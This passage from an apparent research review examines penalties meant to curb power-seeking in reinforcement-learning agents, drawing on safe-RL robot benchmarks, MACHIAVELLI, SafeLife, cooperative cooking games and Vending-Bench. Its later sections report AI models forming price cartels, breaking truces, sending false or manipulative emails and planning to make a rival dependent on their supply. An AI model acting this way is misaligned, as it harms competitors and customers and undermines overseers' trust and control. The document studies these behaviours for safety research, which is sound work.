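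Thomas and colleagues tested their bound on four simulated robots: Hopper, Cheetah, Ant and Humanoid. An episode ended when a robot fell or, for Cheetah, when its head touched the ground. The software calculated the penalty from the highest and lowest rewards so far and used a learned model to simulate ten steps ahead. Over five seeds, the method earned at least as much reward as several safety methods that lacked such a model, and it had a fraction of their violations. The same algorithm had more violations without the penalty. When Thomas and colleagues set the penalty by hand, larger values led to fewer violations but slower learning.

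The guarantee that Thomas and colleagues prove doesn't cover the version they tested. It assumes that the agent plans for the worst outcome its models predict, but they averaged the predictions in their experiments because planning for the worst seemed to make the agent explore too little.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues have since developed the value-range idea further in their 2026 method. Other recent work focuses more on meeting an explicit limit. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) reports violation rates below 0.5 percent on CarGoal and on DoggoGoal, which uses a four-legged robot, with returns close to those of the best older methods. Such results suggest that safety doesn't always require a large sacrifice in performance, at least for robots avoiding hazards.

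### Why hazards are easier than power

Robots in these tasks can sense nearby hazards and incur a cost as soon as they touch one. The simulator tracks every position exactly, so it never misses a contact or reports a false one. An office agent's new access rights, by contrast, may be harmless by themselves but cause damage much later, and a reward model may not classify them as power. If λ adjusts slowly to immediate, perfectly measured costs, it is unlikely to adjust faster to costs that an audit finds months later.

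Touching a hazard also brings no lasting advantage. A robot that earns 24 points in a 1,000-step PointGoal episode averages 0.024 points per step, so cutting through a hazard to save 20 steps gains it about half a point. If it spends ten steps in the hazard, the break-even weight is about 0.05 points per unit of cost. That weight is the same in a 10,000-step episode, because the shortcut still saves 20 steps. In contrast, the office agent's gain from administrator rights would grow with the length of the episode, from 99.4 points over 1,000 undiscounted steps to 999.4 over 10,000.

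The benchmark results therefore can't show how the necessary penalty grows with the horizon. Belouadah and colleagues and Thomas and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 throughout. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives how large λ must be for safety to take priority over reward. If a cost is certain to arrive at the end of the episode, this bound grows with the delay exactly as the worst-case bound for a single late charge does. Such bounds far exceed the weights of around 1 that work in practice when the cost is immediate. Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon in their box-pushing task but didn't test different penalties for blocking the camera.

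Some of the tuning in these experiments would be unsuitable for limiting an agent's acquisition of power. For the methods that Thomas and colleagues compared with their own, the best discount factor for estimating risk was 0.5 or 0.6, depending on the robot. At 0.6, a fall ten steps away counts for less than 1 percent of an immediate one. This is enough foresight for a robot about to lose its balance, but an audit 1,000 steps later would have virtually no effect on the risk estimate.

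The experiments in which a violation ends the episode are better evidence about cases where a company ends the job as soon as the agent takes the rights, and they provide little evidence about an agent that keeps working after it takes power.

The practical difficulties seen in these benchmarks also apply to penalties on acquiring power. A fixed penalty weight that works in one version of a task can fail in a harder one, and an adaptive weight can leave the agent over its safety limit for long periods.

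Researchers could make the benchmarks more informative about power with a small change. The robot's first contact with a hazard would permanently double its speed and incur a single fixed penalty. Training the robot in episodes of 1,000 and 10,000 steps would show whether the penalty needed to keep it away really grows about tenfold, or whether a trained network learns to avoid the hazard with a much smaller penalty.

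## Results where power-seeking itself is measured

Text adventure games resemble the office password example more closely than floor hazards do, because money or influence gained in one scene can help the player in later ones. MACHIAVELLI (Pan et al., 2023) is a collection of 134 such games with more than 572,000 scenes. In each scene, an agent chooses one of several written actions. Labels record ethical violations such as deception, stealing and killing, as well as harm to other characters and gains in power.

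### How MACHIAVELLI scores power

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists the four kinds of power the benchmark counts: physical energy, money, influence on other people's well-being, and social influence. The score for a playthrough is the sum of all four over every scene. Researchers average it over several playthroughs and rescale it so an agent choosing at random scores 100.

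The score measures how much power an agent gains, regardless of its use, so money the agent never spends counts as much as money that leads to a better ending. Because the score is a total, an agent that gets further into a game can score higher without favoring power in any single scene.

Some of the labels are odd. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which tests a detector of AI misbehavior, includes a case where taking an afternoon nap gets the power label but posing as a rich guest does not. The nap may restore energy, but few designers would want to penalize it. The detector was better at finding acquisition when asked about it specifically than when asked how bad each option was. The specific question raised the chance of ranking a labeled option above an unlabeled one by 9.5 percentage points. For harm, the improvement was only 2.7 points. Raters who look for wrongdoing in general may therefore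 overlook much of what an agent acquires.

### A penalty on action values

Pan and colleagues used Q-learning to train agents to earn points in the games. They also trained a version with an "artificial conscience", a language model that scores each action for immorality, harm and power. If a score exceeds a threshold, the software subtracts a fixed amount from the action's Q-value. Like an acquisition penalty, this amount has to outweigh all the extra return that power brings.

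Mujtaba and colleagues ran both agents on ten of the games and compared them with their own method, which adjusts an agent's choices after training. The table shows points as a percentage of those available. The other columns give values relative to a random agent, and "violations" excludes power.

| Agent | Points | All power | Money | Social influence | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
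| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 163.7 | 150.9 | 167.3 | 162.1 |
| Trained with the penalty | 27.7 | 106.3 | 112.7 | 102.0 | 105.7 |
| Adjusted after training, half weight | 15.6 | 96.4 | 91.3 | 87.0 | 100.1 |
| Adjusted after training, full weight | 11.9 | 87.9 | 91.5 | 58.2 | 94.7 |
| Chooses by the true labels | 13.1 | 89.4 | 38.6 | 30.7 | 82.3 |

Training for points raised the agent's power well above the level of random play. The penalty removed 90 percent of that excess, and the agent lost only 11 percent of the points it had gained over random play. This is the most encouraging result for fixed penalties on power, but it suggests that power contributed little to the score in these games. If the agent had needed money to reach the best endings, a penalty that kept it from acquiring money would have lowered its points much more.

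### Adjusting choices after training

The method of Mujtaba and colleagues leaves the trained agent as it is and mixes its choices with those of a classifier that predicts labels such as money or deception:

π(a) = (1 − α)P_agent(a) + αP_classifier(a)

The weight α runs from 0, where the agent decides alone, to 1, where the classifier does.

α isn't a price, so a larger return advantage can't overwhelm it. Suppose the office agent is almost certain to use the password and the classifier gives that action a probability of 2 percent. With α = 0.5, the agent uses the password in 51 percent of encounters, whether the rights are worth 9.4 points or 99.4. But to bring the rate down to 5 percent, α has to be about 0.97, and then the agent's training hardly affects anything it does.

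The games show the same trade-off. At half weight, the agent lost almost half its points, and at full weight it earned no more than a random player. Mujtaba and colleagues describe their method as better aligned than the penalty in training, and its power and violation scores are lower. But the agent trained with the penalty kept most of its skill, so the penalty seems the better choice if the designer can retrain the agent.

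Doubling the weight also did not reduce the acquisition of money, which stayed at about 91. An agent that used the true labels reduced it to 38.6, so the classifier was evidently failing to identify the right actions. Across all labels, the classifiers were right 89 percent of the time on average.

Each agent with access to the true labels avoided only one kind of violation or power. Those that avoided a kind of power cut it to between 31 and 64, but their total power still averaged 89.4. A company that penalizes only administrator rights could see a similarly small fall in the agent's total access. Avoiding power may also increase other misconduct. Mujtaba and colleagues found that when power-seeking fell, killing and stealing tended to fall too, but deception and spying tended to rise. They suggest that deception is often the milder alternative to violence in the games.

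Mujtaba and colleagues also made the penalized agents misbehave by reversing the classifier. For deception, killing and intended harm, violations came close to those of the agent trained without a penalty. Someone who controls the software around an agent may therefore be able to undo the effect of a training penalty without retraining the agent.

### Overseers in two games

Overman and Bayati tested their adaptive penalty on two MACHIAVELLI games, with ten 100-step runs per setting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each action's expected usefulness, and five instances of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged the action for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. They applied the penalty only when the software chose an action and did not train the model on it.

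The experiment measured violations in general, using 13 categories that include betrayal and manipulation but not power. Sonnet 4.5 itself assigned the categories. An action counted against the agent only if a less harmful one was available.

| Target | Violations, Hero of Kendrickstone | Reward | Violations, Pendragon Rising | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
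| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

In Hero of Kendrickstone, the 10 percent target halved violations and lowered the reward from 54.0 to 49.0, a difference no larger than the usual variation between runs. In Pendragon Rising, the same target cut the reward by almost a quarter. Violations evidently earn more reward in Pendragon Rising, and the weight λ also had to rise further there, to an average peak of 0.76, compared with 0.57 in Hero of Kendrickstone.

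These weights would not have to be larger in a longer game. Sonnet scored every action from 0 to 10, so no action could score more than 10 points above the safe default, however long its benefits lasted. This fixes the value of B in the B/κ bound in advance, which makes the method easier to calibrate. But it also removes the horizon's effect, which a test of power-seeking would need to measure.

A smaller experiment by Overman and Bayati shows how a fixed weight fails when conditions change. An agent crosses a grid where it can harm wildlife that is plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. On a sample summer route, an agent with a fixed AUP weight of 0.2 did more harm than one with an adaptive weight (88 compared with 61) and waited longer. In winter, the fixed-weight agent stood still for up to 33 steps and visited 19 squares. The adaptive agent visited 36 squares but did more harm (55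 compared with 19).

### AUP in SafeLife

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) also tested AUP, on a larger scale and with trained neural networks. The test used SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules determine whether cells on a grid live or die. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain patterns. Green cells don't affect its points, and the side-effect score measures how much they differ from how they would have developed without the agent.

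The researchers used a single auxiliary goal and didn't choose it by hand. A network learned to compress images of the game into one number, which they used as the auxiliary reward. They also left out the scaling term.

In the easiest task, the penalized agent caused 28 percent of the side effects of an ordinary agent trained with PPO. In a task with randomly appearing cells, it caused 39 percent and earned 11 percent more reward. The penalty worked less well in the other two tasks, where the agent caused about 75 percent of the ordinary agent's side effects in one and 63 percent in the other, with a lower reward in the latter.

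Turner and colleagues then varied the final weight λ in the easiest task. These runs used a slightly different schedule. The first row shows the ordinary agent.

| λ | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.25 | 31.4 |
| 0.1 | 2.19 | 30.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 12.1 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

The lowest penalty weight halved the side effects with almost no loss of reward. At a weight of 0.5 the agent lost most of its reward, and at 5 it stopped moving. The useful range was narrow, as critics of AUP had feared. The number of auxiliary goals also mattered. With eight instead of one, the agent earned a reward of only 0.2, which surprised the researchers because more goals had helped in their earlier gridworlds.

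SafeLife provides little evidence about how large a penalty on power must be, because the agent earns no reward for destroying green cells. It destroys them because they are in the way or by accident, and a small penalty is enough to make it avoid them more. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty even helped the agent learn, as shaping rewards can. They point out that avoiding side effects might have to reduce an optimal policy's return without reducing a trained policy's return.

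### Power over teammates

*The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Dennis, 2023) directly penalizes each agent at every step for the power its teammates have over it, rather than for its own power. The penalty is λ times that power, which is measured by how much a teammate could reduce the agent's return by acting against it for a single step. This encourages the team to avoid depending on any one member.

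The test was a cooking game in which two agents could share a nearby pot or use private pots farther away. The shared pot was faster, but a teammate could ruin the soup by adding the wrong ingredient. In a 105-step episode, a team could make nine soups if one agent used the shared pot and eight if both used private ones. With λ = 0.25, the team's reward fell from 104.9 to 94.4 and the agents' power over each other fell by 61 percent.

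In a more dangerous version, the wrong ingredient caused an explosion that took away 100,000 points. Li and Dennis set λ at 0.0001 and compared two ways of applying the penalty. One subtracted it at every step. The other made a teammate act destructively with a probability of 0.0001 per step, so that agents would learn from the consequences. Li and Dennis prove that penalties and random sabotage can give the same return on average, yet the results were very different:

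| Training | Reward | Power over agent 1 | Power over agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 104.7 | 139,950 | 242,364 |
| Rare sabotage | 105.0 | 297,351 | 78,370 |
| Penalty at every step | 94.2 | 138 | 132 |

The agents rarely experienced sabotage, so they had little to learn from. This suggests that the office agent may learn much more from a small penalty on every acquisition than from a huge fine that an auditor imposes once in 10,000 attempts, even if both have the same expected value. The two are equivalent in the inequality because it describes an agent that already knows what to expect.

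A team can reduce dependence while its members still acquire power. An agent could lower its own penalty by taking control of the shared pot, as long as this didn't increase its teammate's power over it. That would raise the teammate's penalty, but each agent in this method trains on its own.

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) reward a robot for the power that people have. They measure a person's power roughly by the number of goals the person could achieve, with less credit for goals that might fail. The robot has no task reward, so there is no separate gain for a penalty to outweigh. The designer still has to measure power correctly, and a robot that tries to increase people's power over the long run might need some power itself.

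### A simulated year in business

In business simulations, agents can gain advantages that last much longer than a game scene. In Vending-Bench, a language model runs a vending machine, orders stock, negotiates with suppliers and pays daily fees. When the benchmark appeared in February 2025, models often lost track of what they were doing. *Vending-Bench* (2025) describes agents that wrongly believed an order had arrived and then abandoned the business or became absorbed in irrelevant problems, and even the best model had runs like this.

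The second version of Vending-Bench lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *vending bench 2*. TechFeed, summarizing press reports, says a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. In the Arena version, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

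Models now do well at this. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into an average of just over $8,000 and formed a price cartel in the Arena. By August, Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Over six Arena runs, it broke 11 truces with competitors and refunded customers a total of $8.54.

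Some of this conduct is plain dishonesty, but some is an attempt to gain market power that pays off later. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, published in June 2026 by Andon Labs, which runs the benchmark, reports that Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor buy its stock from it, creating "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain" that would let it dictate the competitor's prices. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 also became a wholesaler, without anyone suggesting it, and offered rivals discounts if they followed its retail prices.

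Newer models didn't consistently behave better or worse than older ones. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reported no deceptive or power-seeking conduct by Claude Opus 4.8, which also earned less than its predecessors. The model still joined some cartels. In other Andon Labs simulations, Opus 4.8 formed cartels in 4 of 12 runs and Fable 5 did so in 9 of 12.

Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show how much restraint reduces the final balance. The benchmark also doesn't penalize misconduct itself, so a cartel or an unpaid refund lowers the balance only if someone in the simulation reacts to it. Opus 4.8 declined to collude partly because of the risk of punishment, so the prospect of a penalty may sometimes be enough to deter a model.

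The prompts also add incentives. *Andon Labs*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card, describes an Arena test of Claude Mythos Preview in which the prompt included a threat to shut down the less profitable agents. Under that threat, weakening a competitor helps an agent survive even if it earns the agent nothing.

### Conduct over the year

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest count of misconduct in the Arena, covering 20 runs with 13 models. The researchers had a language model classify 2,583 emails between the agents and checked factual claims against the simulator's records. They found threats, manipulation, collusion or false claims in 12.6 percent of the emails and in every run. Two other models classified the emails and gave shares of 11.5 and 10.4 percent. The agents were instructed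 to run a profitable business, and their instructions neither encouraged nor prohibited deception or collusion.

About 65 percent of these emails contained false claims and 21 percent involved collusion, so the count isn't a measure of power-seeking. Many of the false claims could have been mistakes. The agents' reasoning was available for 218 of the flagged emails and explicitly confirmed a bad intention in only 33. Among the 12 models compared, more capable ones were no more likely to misbehave, which doesn't support the idea that better optimizers always seek more of an advantage.

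Li and colleagues expected misconduct to increase over the year, but the odds that an email was misaligned fell by about 10 percent every 30 days, to roughly a quarter of their initial level by the end. An optimal policy would also seek power mostly at the beginning, when it has the most time left to benefit from it. But agents might have tested their competitors early on and then settled into a routine. Bankruptcies could also have removed some of the worst offenders, although the decline appeared within individual agents too. Li and colleagues say that runs of different lengths would help distinguish these explanations. If the remaining time matters, an agent in month six of a six-month run should behave differently from one in month six of a year-long run.

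### An experiment that varies both

None of these experiments measures how much power an agent acquires while varying both the size of a penalty and the length of the horizon. Mujtaba and colleagues measured power at several weights, but their games had fixed lengths. Turner and colleagues raised λ fiftyfold but measured damage to green cells rather than power. The vending simulations have a long horizon and real opportunities for market power, but they impose no penalty and don't vary the horizon.

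A business simulation could close this gap. Suppose that on day 10, a supplier offers the agent an exclusive contract that shuts out its competitors and adds $5 to its profit on every later day. The researchers run the simulation for 30, 90 or 365 days and tell the agent that signing will reduce its final score by a certain amount. An agent that maximizes its score would behave as follows:

| Charge for the contract | 30 days | 90 days | 365 days |
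|---|---|---|---|
| None | signs | signs | signs |
| $200 once | declines | signs | signs |
| $800 once | declines | declines | signs |
| $3,000 once | declines | declines | declines |
| $6 per day | declines | declines | declines |

The contract is worth $100 in the shortest run and $1,775 in the longest, so the break-even penalty rises almost eighteenfold. If a $200 charge deterred a model equally well at every length, the model would be responding to the presence of a penalty more than to its size. The charge should come off the final score rather than the agent's cash, because a $3,000 fine would bankrupt a business that starts with $500. The experiment would also need a version in which the contract earns nothing, to show how often the agent signs or avoids it for other reasons.

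With 20 runs for each of the 15 combinations, the experiment could reliably distinguish a model that signs 80 percent of the time from one that signs 40 percent of the time. TechFeed puts a Vending-Bench 2 run at 60 to 100 million tokens. At that rate, the experiment would use roughly 8 to 13 billion tokens, so a simpler simulation would be more practical. *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated economy of AI-run firms under pressure to meet performance targets, already records every proposal, negotiation and trade. Researchers could use such records to measure how dependent other firms become on the agent, since it could gain control without signing the contract.

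This would test how existing models plan when they know about a charge. To find out what models learn from reinforcement learning, researchers would have to train a separate copy under each combination, then offer each copy a new kind of contract with no charge.
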